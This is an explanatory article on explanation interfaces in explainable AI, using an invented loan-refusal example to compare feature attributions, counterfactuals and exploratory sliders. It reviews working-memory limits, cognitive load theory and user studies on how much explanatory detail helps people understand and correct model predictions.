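# Explanatory and exploratory interfaces for explainable AI: how much explanation people can take in

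## What is an explanation interface, and why can it show too much?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the demand for it comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its own rules from examples. In a large neural network, these rules are millions of interacting numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by reading them. A doctor or a bank clerk can therefore get a prediction that is usually right without knowing what it is based on. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) divides the remedies into two groups: choosing a model simple enough to read directly, and keeping the complicated model but using a second method to explain its predictions.

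An explanation interface is everything an explainable AI system shows that its user can read or act on. It may present one finished explanation or let people probe the model themselves. Examples include a bar chart of what counted for and against an applicant, a sentence in a letter, and a slider that changes an input and reruns the model. The literature also uses the term "explanation user interface", or XUI. *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of 91 publications, defines an XUI by the user's ability to interact with the output directly, but in practice it also counts static charts and plain text.

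### From the model to the screen

Treating the interface as a separate task goes back to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, listed explainable models, the explanation interface and the psychology of explanation as separate items. The programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building models and interfaces and a twelfth working on the psychology. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that the rule-based AI systems of earlier decades could print a trace of every inference step. Users still did not get what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

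In this view, an explanation reaches its reader in two stages. First, a method examines the model and computes a raw explanation, typically a list of numbers. Then the interface selects from those numbers, orders them, and presents them as text or graphics. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of attention scores, the weights a language model places on the words it is processing. Engineers can extract the scores as a grid of numbers, and designers can colour the same grid as a heat map, which most people find far easier to read.

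Chromik and Butz note that researchers can evaluate the first stage by measuring how well the raw explanation matches the model, but for the second they have to ask whether a particular audience benefits from the explanation. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that an automatic score for explainability would be convenient, but conclude that experiments with human users are necessary.

In software, the two stages are less separate than this suggests. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-SYS*, a reference design for explanation systems, that every new action a user can take on the screen needs code behind it that can compute the answer in time. The split still helps locate a failure, because an explanation that is correct when it leaves the first stage can be useless by the time somebody reads it.

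### One declined loan, explained several ways

An invented example makes the main kinds of explanation easier to compare. A bank scores loan applicants with a model that uses six facts about each applicant. The average applicant scores 62, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Ms A scores 46, so the bank turns her down.

| What the model looks at | Contribution (points) | Running total |
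|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | | 62 |
| Debt ratio | −14 | 48 |
| Missed payments | −9 | 39 |
| Income | +5 | 44 |
| Years in job | +3 | 47 |
| Loan size | −2 | 45 |
| Account age | +1 | 46 |

The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results. Each percentage point of debt ratio (the share of income spent on repaying debts) subtracts 0.7 points. Her ratio is 45%, which is 20 percentage points above the average of 25%, so she loses 14 points.

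This table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP, the best-known method for producing such tables, on a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value, φ = w(x − average). For the debt ratio, this gives −0.7 × (45 − 25) = −14. The formula assumes that the inputs vary independently, which income and debt ratio in a real bank would not.

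Most models are not linear, so the effect of one fact depends on the others. For these models, SHAP adds the facts one at a time, records how much each moves the expected score, and averages the results over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the starting value and the contributions must add up to the model's output, as they do for Ms A (62 − 16 = 46).

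A reader can still easily misread the table. The +5 beside income is how much more her income contributes to the model's output than an average income would, not its total contribution, and the row doesn't show this comparison.

Ms A may care less about the breakdown than about getting a loan next year. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as something companies could give to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have been offered the loan with an income of £45,000. Ms A's explanation would be that if her debt ratio had been 25% and everything else the same, she would have scored 60 and received the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help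 people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internals, which a layperson could hardly reason about.

The ideal counterfactual, in their account, changes as little as possible. They add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some facts are easier to change than others. Ms A, for example, cannot undo a missed payment. Even an average payment record would have taken her only to 55, which the counterfactual about debt does not show. That counterfactual is short partly because it leaves out the other five rows.

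Explanation by example uses similar cases. The bank could show Ms A an earlier applicant with similar debts and a similar record whom it also turned down, or a nearly identical applicant with lower debts whom it approved. She would then have to work out for herself what the cases have in common.

Every explanation so far has been local, meaning that it concerns one decision. A global explanation covers the whole model. For the bank's linear model, a complete global explanation would be the list of six weights plus a constant. A neural network has no such list, so researchers commonly train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it. Imitation can also produce local explanations. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Local explanations dominate at least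 in research on language, where 46 of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues surveyed offered them.

Imitation raises the question of fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Lundberg and Lee observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, which is why Ms A's table has perfect fidelity. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that a stand-in can match a network's outputs while working in a completely different way. Liao and Varshney take this concern seriously but defend approximation for some purposes. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the exact causal chain, but a rough rule that is easier to think with may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next output.

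The second stage can lose fidelity too. Suppose the bank's letter names only the two largest contributions, debt ratio and missed payments. Both figures are correct, but a reader who calculates the score from them gets 39, seven points below the real score, because the omitted facts mostly raised her score. The obvious remedy is to print all six rows, or even to add the weights, the averages and the model's error rate.

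### Why a correct explanation can be too much

Working memory, the small store in which people keep the information they are currently thinking with, limits how much of an explanation they can take in. The psychologist George Miller made this limit famous in 1956 with a paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, considers the number a less important part of that paper than the unit of storage, the chunk. A chunk is a group of items that belong together for the person remembering them. Someone who knows the abbreviations can store FBICIAUSA as three chunks instead of nine letters.

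Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller's figure of seven was a rough estimate and partly a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is between three and five chunks. Miller wrote to Cowan that he had known even while preparing the original lecture that one version of the memory test gave only about four.

Not everyone accepts the lower estimate, partly because different tests give different results. In one common task, people briefly see an array of coloured squares and judge whether one has changed colour, which usually gives a result of three or four. In another, they press a learned key for each feature of a figure, which gives about six. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran both and found a gap of only one unit between the second task and a brief version of the first. They attribute the difference to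 the attention people spend on carrying out the task itself. If that holds outside the laboratory, working out how to read a chart uses some of the same limited capacity that people need for its content.

The limit of four applies to how many things Ms A must relate at once, so she can still use a table with six rows, because she can look back at the numbers instead of memorising them. To check whether paying down debt would be enough, she needs her score, the 14 points and the threshold of 60, which is manageable. To check whether a clean payment record and a smaller loan would do instead, she needs two contributions, a running sum and the threshold, and has to remember what she was trying to find out. Bringing both to the average would leave her at 57. An experienced loan officer barely notices any of this, because the officer sees a single chunk, the familiar pattern of an ordinary applicant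 with too much debt.

Cognitive load theory bases its advice for teaching on these facts about memory. The educational psychologist John Sweller introduced it in 1988, and Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) present the revised version in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. New information has to pass through working memory before it can be stored in long-term memory. Once it is stored there, the limits of working memory effectively stop applying to it. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, and too much of it impairs learning. The theory divides this load by its source.

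Intrinsic load depends on how many elements of the subject matter a person has to consider together, given what that person already knows. Sweller and colleagues illustrate it with the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one item but a beginner has to assemble from squiggles. Ms A can understand the figure −14 only by considering it together with her own ratio, the average ratio and the price per percentage point. Better graphic design will not change that, but the bank can explain less or first teach her the background she lacks.

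Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. The bank might print the contributions on one page and the threshold in a footnote on another, list the rows alphabetically, and give every figure to four decimal places. Ms A would then spend her attention finding and matching numbers. The bank could fix all of this without removing any facts about the decision.

Germane load is the working memory used to deal with intrinsic load. Ms A uses it to work out that 20 excess percentage points at 0.7 each make 14, and that 14 is exactly what separates her from a loan. Sweller's group originally treated germane load as a third quantity that filled whatever room extraneous load left free. Total load should then have stayed constant when teachers improved their materials, but many experiments found that it fell. In the 2019 version, germane load instead shifts effort from the presentation to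 the substance without adding to the total. A 2026 paper on biology teaching, *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, reports that recent studies treat germane load as part of intrinsic load.

The two-part version is probably enough for explanation interfaces. It implies that designers can cut extraneous load as far as their skill allows, but can cut intrinsic load for a given reader only by leaving something out. What they leave out may be what made the explanation accurate, as with the bank's two-item letter.

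People who work with these systems often complain of overload. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, reports that cognitive overload is a significant problem, and one interviewee thought presenting the information progressively would help. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which long lists of attributes and complex graphics raised cognitive load, but also others in which oversimplified explanations reduced trust.

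Researchers usually measure load by asking people to rate it, most often with the NASA-TLX, a NASA questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), an experiment on explaining an optimisation algorithm, average mental demand was 64.1 out of 100 without explanations and 59.4 with explanations in the form of rules, so an explanation can also reduce mental demand. Researchers measure objective understanding with a test, such as having people predict the model's output from its explanation, as *Transferable XAI* (2026) does. They measure self-reported understanding by asking people how well they think they understand. The two measures do not always agree.

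## What separates an explanatory interface from an exploratory one?

An explanatory interface conveys one explanation prepared in advance, while an exploratory interface lets users investigate the model's behaviour themselves. For example, Ms A's bank could send her a letter that names her debt ratio and missed payments, or give her a web page where she changes her own figures and watches her score move. Chromik and Butz define the two kinds of interface in nearly these terms and credit the distinction to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman.

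### Shneiderman's case for prevention

The distinction comes from Shneiderman's *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), which makes 15 recommendations for trustworthy AI systems. Explainable interfaces are one of the five meant for software teams. According to a summary in the science magazine Research Features, they are included because someone whose mortgage application fails needs to know how to change their behaviour or whether to challenge the decision.

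The following year, in the podcast episode *Why Ben Shneiderman is Writing a Book* (O'Neill, 2021), Shneiderman went further and argued that a good interface should leave people with little to ask about. Methods such as SHAP and LIME are post-hoc, meaning that the model produces a result and the person affected then asks what happened. Shneiderman found the idea appealing but had seen few successes. It took him years to find one good interface for post-hoc explanations, and he thought even the DARPA programme had not properly worked out what such interfaces should look like. He preferred interfaces that prevent the need for an explanation at the end. Amazon's checkout does this by taking a shopper through seven steps and letting them go back and change any of them. TurboTax, a program for filing US tax returns, does the same with much more complicated material.

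In *Human-Centered AI*, a June 2021 talk, Shneiderman calls an explanation that comes after the result "retrospective". He calls an interface "prospective" if it is interactive, visual and exploratory, with the goal to "prevent confusion and surprise". Shneiderman takes a milder position in *Responsible AI*, an August 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, where interactive exploration is a complement to explanations of mortgage and parole decisions, not a replacement.

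The milder version is easier to defend. Shoppers already understand every step of a checkout, and tax software applies published rules. But a bank could walk Ms A through six simple questions and still surprise her with a score of 46 at the end. To prevent the surprise, the score would have to change as she typed, which requires an interface with live access to the model. Banks have reason to hesitate over this, because applicants could also use it to work out which answers to shade. Shneiderman's arguments draw on long experience of interface design, but they do not include an experiment in which prevention worked better than explanation.

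Shneiderman's preference for direct control is much older than explainable AI. Stumpf's (2024) lecture slides, *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)*, include a 1990s debate between him and Pattie Maes in their history of the field. Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, favoured software agents that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. Shneiderman favoured screens on which people act for themselves and see the effect at once.

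### What if the user cannot change the inputs?

Shneiderman's 2020 article, as quoted in an anonymous reader's notes titled *Questioning the AI Informing Design Practices for Explainable AI User Experiences*, says exploration works best when the inputs are "actionable, that is, users have control and can change the inputs". Where users lack that control, designers need alternatives. Chromik and Butz repeat the condition in their definition of exploratory interfaces.

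Ms A's application only partly meets the condition. She can pay down debt, and each percentage point she takes off her debt ratio adds 0.7 points to her score. She can also ask for a smaller loan. With sliders for both, she would find that an average-sized loan raises her score to 48, and that she could then pass with a debt ratio of 27% instead of the 25% given in the counterfactual explanation. At 28% she would just miss, with a score of 59.9. A single prepared counterfactual could not have shown her this trade-off. Her years in the job and the age of her account will change only if she waits, and she cannot undo the missed payments.

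Ms A could still learn something from a slider for missed payments. If she believes the bank's record of them is wrong, the slider would show her that correcting it to an average record would not be enough to get her the loan. "Control" can therefore mean changing an input on the screen or changing it in life. Someone who wants a better outcome next time needs both, but someone who wants to understand or contest a decision can learn a good deal from the first alone. The drawback is that Ms A may use her limited attention on a number she can do nothing about.

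*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes Feature Space Navigator, a tool built around this kind of choice. It works with any model, including one whose internals nobody can inspect, and shows the areas in which the model would return the outcome the user wants. Users pick the input they are most comfortable changing and move its slider towards a better score. They can move only one input at a time, but the changes accumulate, so they can reach any combination. The tool is meant to reduce the need for a separate explanation algorithm. In Ms A's case, a smaller loan would usually mean smaller repayments and so a lower debt ratio, but she would have to move the loan and debt ratio sliders separately.

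A medical scan fits the condition much worse. If a model reads a chest X-ray and reports a likely tumour, neither the patient nor the doctor can choose to have different pixels, although the doctor can order another scan. The doctor could blank out a patch of the lung on the screen and rerun the model. But the model probably wasn't trained on anything like a lung with a grey square in it, so a change in the output might be due mostly to the square and not the tissue underneath. It would be better to show the doctor a heat map of the regions that most affected the output, or earlier scans that resemble this one.

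Doctors can still explore the explanations. Chromik and Butz include an interactive chest X-ray system that combines several forms of explanation and has an "urgent" mode, which shows a hurried physician only simple explanations with high confidence. The physician changes which explanations appear, not the scan. Labarta and colleagues' 2026 restatement of Shneiderman's distinction allows for this. In it, users of an exploratory interface investigate "explanations and model behavior", whereas Chromik and Butz mentioned only the model's behaviour. Labarta and colleagues count an explanation as interactive if a user's action can change which model or explanation the interface shows, compares or tests.

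This definition is broad. It fits the scan, but it also covers a button that switches between two finished charts, which gives the user no way to test a guess about the model. With her sliders, Ms A can predict that a smaller loan will be enough, try it, and find that she was wrong.

### Three choices in one pair

Explanatory and exploratory interfaces are hard to separate partly because the two terms combine three design choices: how many explanations are available, who controls which ones are shown, and whether the user sees them before or after the decision. In Shneiderman's examples, these choices tend to go together. A post-hoc report gives one explanation, chosen by the designer, after the decision, while a prospective interface offers many possible views before it and lets the user choose among them. But the choices can be combined in other ways, as some invented variations on Ms A's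 loan show.

| What the bank provides | Explanations available | Who steers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | One | Bank | After |
| Leaflet with the six weights | One | Bank | Before |
| Tour of five charts with a "Next" button | Several | Bank | After |
| Sliders on the refusal page | Many | Ms A | After |
| Sliders on the application form | Many | Ms A | Before |

The two slider pages could run on the same code, but one helps Ms A understand a refusal and the other might help her avoid it, which is Shneiderman's argument for prevention. The leaflet is also prospective, although nobody can explore it, and it might work quite well for a linear model with six inputs.

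*One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a 2019 paper by Arya and colleagues, draws a distinction similar to Shneiderman's, between static and interactive explanations. In the wording that Chromik and Butz quote, a static explanation "does not change in response to feedback from the consumer", while an interactive one lets people ask for more detail or another type of explanation until they are satisfied. The distinction depends on who controls the explanation and how much there is to explore, not on timing or access to the model. A bank's letter with a "more detail" link is therefore interactive even if the bank wrote every word in advance, as is often the case when designers use progressive disclosure.

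People who make data graphics also contrast explanatory with exploratory work, but they mean a difference of purpose. *Taking advantage of the software product line paradigm*, a paper on tools for studying graduate employment in Spain, describes an explanatory graphic as one that begins with a question and uses data to answer it. An exploratory graphic helps people who do not yet have a clear question to find patterns worth asking about. The same person may do both, exploring first and then drawing an explanatory chart of the patterns they found. An analyst at Ms A's bank might likewise spend a week probing the model to write one good paragraph for the refusal letter.

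This suggests a weakness of exploratory interfaces for the public. The analyst has a week and knows what a model is. But Ms A already has clear questions (why not, and what now?), and an interface meant for people looking for questions may give her more work than she wanted.

Explorable explanations are a compromise between explanatory and exploratory interfaces. The designer Bret Victor proposed them as a way of writing. *Why Change My Design* (2023) describes how the writer replaces fixed pictures and numbers with small widgets in the text, which readers adjust to see the graphs change. The game designer Nicky Case used the technique to teach game theory, and Pierre Dragicevic and colleagues applied it to research papers, so that readers can rerun a study's analysis under different assumptions. The writer still chooses the subject, the order and the point. A bank could write "your debt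 ratio lowered your score by 14 points" and make the ratio adjustable, so that Ms A would have something to try without having to design her own investigation.

### MYCIN, between the two

Some AI systems let users ask for explanations before modern machine learning. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. It used hundreds of if-then rules written with medical experts and presented the doctor with a series of questions. At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the reason for it.

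Stumpf reproduces an example in which MYCIN has asked whether a case of meningitis is hospital-acquired. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help it determine which organisms may be causing the infection. It then gives a numbered list of what it has already established, including that the infection is meningitis and that no organisms were visible in a stained sample. The doctor can type HOW and a statement's number to see how the program reached that statement from the evidence, or type WHY again to see the larger goal behind the question, a step closer to the diagnosis.

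On the three choices, MYCIN was partly explanatory and partly exploratory. It offered many short explanations before it recommended a treatment. The doctor chose which ones to see, but the program determined what to ask next and drew every answer from its own rules. Neither command let the doctor try out a different patient. A doctor could therefore follow the reasoning as far as the rules went without seeing how close the case was to a different conclusion, which a slider shows quickly.

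Later researchers on expert systems wanted more from an explanation facility. Chromik and Butz take four requirements from Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris and turn them into design principles for modern interfaces. The requirements are explanations in natural language, answers to follow-up questions, more than one way of explaining, and sensitivity to what the user knows and wants. None of the publications they reviewed applied all four in one interface, which they think is reasonable because an experiment with so many components would be hard to interpret.

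### Seven kinds of interaction

For that review, Chromik and Butz searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, in December 2020 and kept 91 of 146 results. Of these, 57 presented an interface and 34 discussed interaction more conceptually. They sorted the work by what the interaction was for, using seven concepts from Kasper Hornbæk and Antti Oulasvirta's general theory of human-computer interaction. The last column below gives the number of interfaces their diagrams list as static and as interactive.

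| Concept | What the interface is for | Example | Static / interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Conveying one accurate, complete explanation | Heat maps meant to help people anticipate an image classifier | 10 / 1 |
| Dialogue | Letting users ask again and again | Adjustable applicant data for a university admissions model | 0 / 4 |
| Control | Getting the model to behave as the user wants | Adjustable thresholds for a criminal justice model | 2 / 5 |
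| Experience | Managing expectations and trust | Stating the model's accuracy before people use it | 3 / 2 |
| Optimal behaviour | Helping people do well enough with limited attention | Pointing out ambiguous predictions to physicians | 5 / 7 |
| Tool use | Learning about a subject through the model | Feedback on a chess player's intended moves | 7 / 10 |
| Embodied action | Coordinating a person and an AI system on a shared task | A rescue robot and a commander with an outdated map | 0 / 5 |

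Transmission corresponds closely to the explanatory interface and dialogue to the exploratory one, but together they cover only 15 of the 61 interfaces in the table. The other five concepts describe reasons for interacting that the explanatory/exploratory distinction leaves out. In control, for instance, users change the model as well as investigate it. In embodied action, both the user and the system can take the initiative. One system in the review follows a person's moves in a cooperative game and interrupts when a mistake has made the shared goal unreachable.

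Sorting the publications took some judgement, because many interfaces would fit under two concepts. The first author assigned each publication to the concept it seemed mainly to apply, with feedback from the second author. The totals of 27 static and 34 interactive interfaces also overstate how common interactive interfaces are. The search covered only publications tied to one professional group within human-computer interaction, and it required words such as "interactive" or "user interface", so it was unlikely to find a paper that simply printed a SHAP chart.

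### What researchers build now

More recent surveys find that many interfaces still give users nothing to explore. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) analysed 100 articles, of which 85 described their explanations in enough detail to classify. Of the 86 designs in those 85 articles, 42 were static, such as prepared text or screenshots of a prototype.

The other half is less exploratory than it sounds. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) sorted interfaces by what users do with them and found that the most common type, at 37.7%, was "instructing", or giving the system commands. Often the only command was a click on "Next" in a fixed sequence of explanations. More exploratory interfaces let users sort or filter an explanation, and a few let them change a parameter's value, as Ms A's sliders do. Two publications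 used a chatbot, which seems very few now that so many people talk to language models every day.

In their systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) treat interactivity and adaptability to different users as the two fundamental aspects of explanation interfaces. Besides charts and text, they mention explanations that use sound or objects people can touch. They think the field has paid too little attention to designing with users, and cite several studies that found most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. With the review they released HERMES, a platform that guides people in designing and evaluating explanation interfaces.

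## When does more detail stop helping?

If working memory limits how much explanation people can take in, extra detail should at some point stop helping readers and start getting in their way. Experiments have found that point in very different places. In a small 2013 study, laypeople understood a music recommender best when they were given its fullest explanation. In a much larger experiment on apartment prices, showing people just two numbers made them worse at correcting a model's mistakes.

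### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) divides an explanation's fidelity into soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. The bank's two-item letter to Ms A is sound, since both figures are correct, but incomplete. If the bank ran a neural network but sent her the rules of a small decision tree that imitates it, the letter would be less sound, because it would describe a simpler model than the one that turned her down.

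To vary the two separately, the researchers built a music recommender. For each participant, it searched 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar taste and picked artists those people listened to. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of the artists' songs the participant would like. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper. After each song, they told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen it.

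| Version | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty score | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule about a single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Yes |

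The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones. People with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. Those with sound explanations that left a lot out did about as badly. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to work best.

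Simplifying explanations at the expense of accuracy also caused problems. People whose sheets explained each song by a single feature gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one of them could not see why the computer kept relying on loudness and ignoring everything else. They also reported more mental demand, although simplification is meant to reduce it. Oddly, they still found the explanations well worth the effort, more so than people with the medium version did.

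With only four or five people per version, one or two talkative participants could have produced the ranking. The score may also favour long explanations, because a fuller sheet gives people more correct things to repeat. But one finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though their sheets listed every input. One person read the sheet several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics.

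In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) turned this work into design rules. In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. Two rules are that the explanation should be sound and complete, and a third is headed "But Don't Overwhelm". Four more rules cover the corrections. Users should be able to act on the explanation, undo their corrections, see that the system respects them, and see each small change that results.

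The first three rules conflict with each other, and the researchers resolved this by simplifying the model. Their demonstration program, which sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder, did about as well with 10 words as with 50. So they limited it to 10 and showed all of them, rather than letting it use 50 and explaining only the most important few. This kept the explanation short without leaving anything out. Designers can copy this approach only where a simple model performs about as well as a complicated one, which is often not the case for images.

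In the experiment, 77 people had 30 minutes to improve the program's sorting. Forty of them had the explanations and could edit them, while 37 could only put messages in the right folder. On a later test of how the program worked, the people with explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the others' 10.4. The researchers found no difference in workload between the groups on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

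The 52% probably overstates what people had learned. The explanation group could see a chart of the program's important words during the test, and most of the gain came from questions about inconspicuous words (6.8 out of 8, against 2.8). The program also took into account how many messages each folder already held. Although the interface explained this next to every message, people averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it, and most got none right. Apparently, people did not take in all of a complete explanation, even for a ten-word model.

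### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

The most worrying result about detail comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In its four experiments, 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model like the one at Ms A's bank.

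Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. For some people the model used only two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some could see the model's weights, while for others the model was a black box. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people either worked without a model or went through three steps for each apartment: guess what the model would predict, see its prediction, and estimate the real price. People who saw the two-weight model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who used the eight-fact black-box model, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

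The last apartment tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same result. For a less peculiar apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

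They suggest information overload as the cause, since people busy with the weights fail to notice the strange layout. But people who can see the weights can also work out the model's inflated price themselves and, having written it down, may stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The third experiment asked 1,000 people to price every apartment before they heard of any model, and the difference between visible and hidden weights disappeared, which fits both explanations.

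The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference.

Anchoring on one's own guess therefore can't be the full explanation. Distraction seems a better description than overload, because the researchers never measured mental load, and the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, whose two weights are well within Cowan's limit for working memory. The visible sum directed attention to bathrooms and floor area, and it left out the fact that mattered, the single bedroom. A visible calculation may also feel like a justification. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had considered this before the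 first experiment, when they declined to predict which group would be better at catching mistakes.

The evidence for real overload comes from people who saw the model's eight weights. In the first two experiments, they were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from its good advice and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than their tests of hypotheses registered in advance.

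A common argument for transparency is that people who can see how a model reached its answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Many plans for human oversight of automated decisions depend on this. In these experiments, seeing the model's workings made people worse at noticing its largest errors. Suppose a clerk at Ms A's bank had typed her debt ratio as 45% when it was 25%. A loan officer looking at the table of contributions would see a −14 that adds up correctly with the other rows, and might be less likely to question the 45% than an officer who had only her application and the score.

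Seeing a model's internals can still help some people. The researchers designed the trap by reading the weights, which made it obvious that the model overvalued bathrooms. They had time to examine the model, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that interfaces could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimates first, or hide a model's internals until users ask for them.

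### Which explanations tire people?

The apartment experiments varied the amount of detail within one kind of explanation, whereas *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) compared different kinds. The study recruited 271 prospective physicians, of whom 246 passed the quality checks, and had them judge whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each participant worked once with no explanation and once with each of five types, rating their mental effort from 1 to 7 after every image.

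| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 |
| How the whole model works | 5 | 55% | 51.7 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 49.8 |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60.1 |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 |
| Why the model gave this answer | 2 | 87% | 34.5 |

The task took less effort with any type of explanation than with none. The global explanation gave the most information, but it was nearly as tiring as having no explanation and barely improved accuracy. The easiest type marked the part of the image that contributed to the model's answer. Counterfactuals are meant to help laypeople but did surprisingly badly, perhaps because people can't change a scan the way they can change a debt ratio.

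The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because, without an explanation, the students were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. People who can't read an X-ray have good reason to follow whatever a system seems to indicate, and this one was right about 96% of the time on its validation images. Herm acknowledges that a short task time could be a sign of overreliance. The accuracy figures also combine all images, so they don't show whether the students would have noticed an error by the model, which is the question the apartment evidence raises about explanations that feel easy.

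Practising clinicians reacted much less. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025) asked 28 of them, mostly radiologists, to diagnose ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians diagnosed ten images without help, then ten at each of four levels of AI support: the AI's diagnosis alone, then the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally a map showing which parts of that location the AI was more or less sure of.

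Mental demand did not differ significantly between the bare diagnosis and any of the three more detailed levels, where the estimates were 0.04 to 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale. Stress was higher at all three levels, but the increase was significant only when the tumour's location first appeared (0.39 points). Stress fell when the researchers added more detail. In their discussion, Rezaeian and colleagues write that the most detailed level raised mental demand, but their estimates do not support this.

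Everyone went through the levels in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have masked an effect or created one. With 28 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in load. Clinicians did clearly respond to one small detail, the AI's probabilities. When the highest was below 90%, they trusted the AI's suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer over the image. Those are sensible reactions to an uncertain suggestion, and they required only a glance at a number.

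Financial staff seem to want less detail than the people who supervise them. Maathuis (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, asked six people who work with AI-supported decisions in business lending or car insurance fraud detection to rank up to five designs for each of four kinds of explanation. A workshop of compliance officers, consultants, developers and others then rated the designs by dividing 100 imaginary dollars among them. The six users preferred concise visual explanations, such as a few decision rules or a chart placing the case among similar ones. The workshop participants often favoured more complete and technical versions.

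The users did not agree with each other, either. Of the first three, one ranked a particular counterfactual design first and another ranked it fourth. With six participants, the study can only be exploratory, and it was presented that way. It measured what people liked, not what they understood, and the two can differ. The medium-detail explanation that Kulesza and colleagues tested in 2013 also looked like a reasonable compromise, but it did not work best, as they had expected it to.

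### Task, expertise and time

These studies agree that explaining a whole model to newcomers judging one case is a poor use of their attention. Herm's students and the people shown eight weights both struggled with such explanations. The studies conflict on whether fuller explanations help in general, since participants in the music study did best with a nearly complete one.

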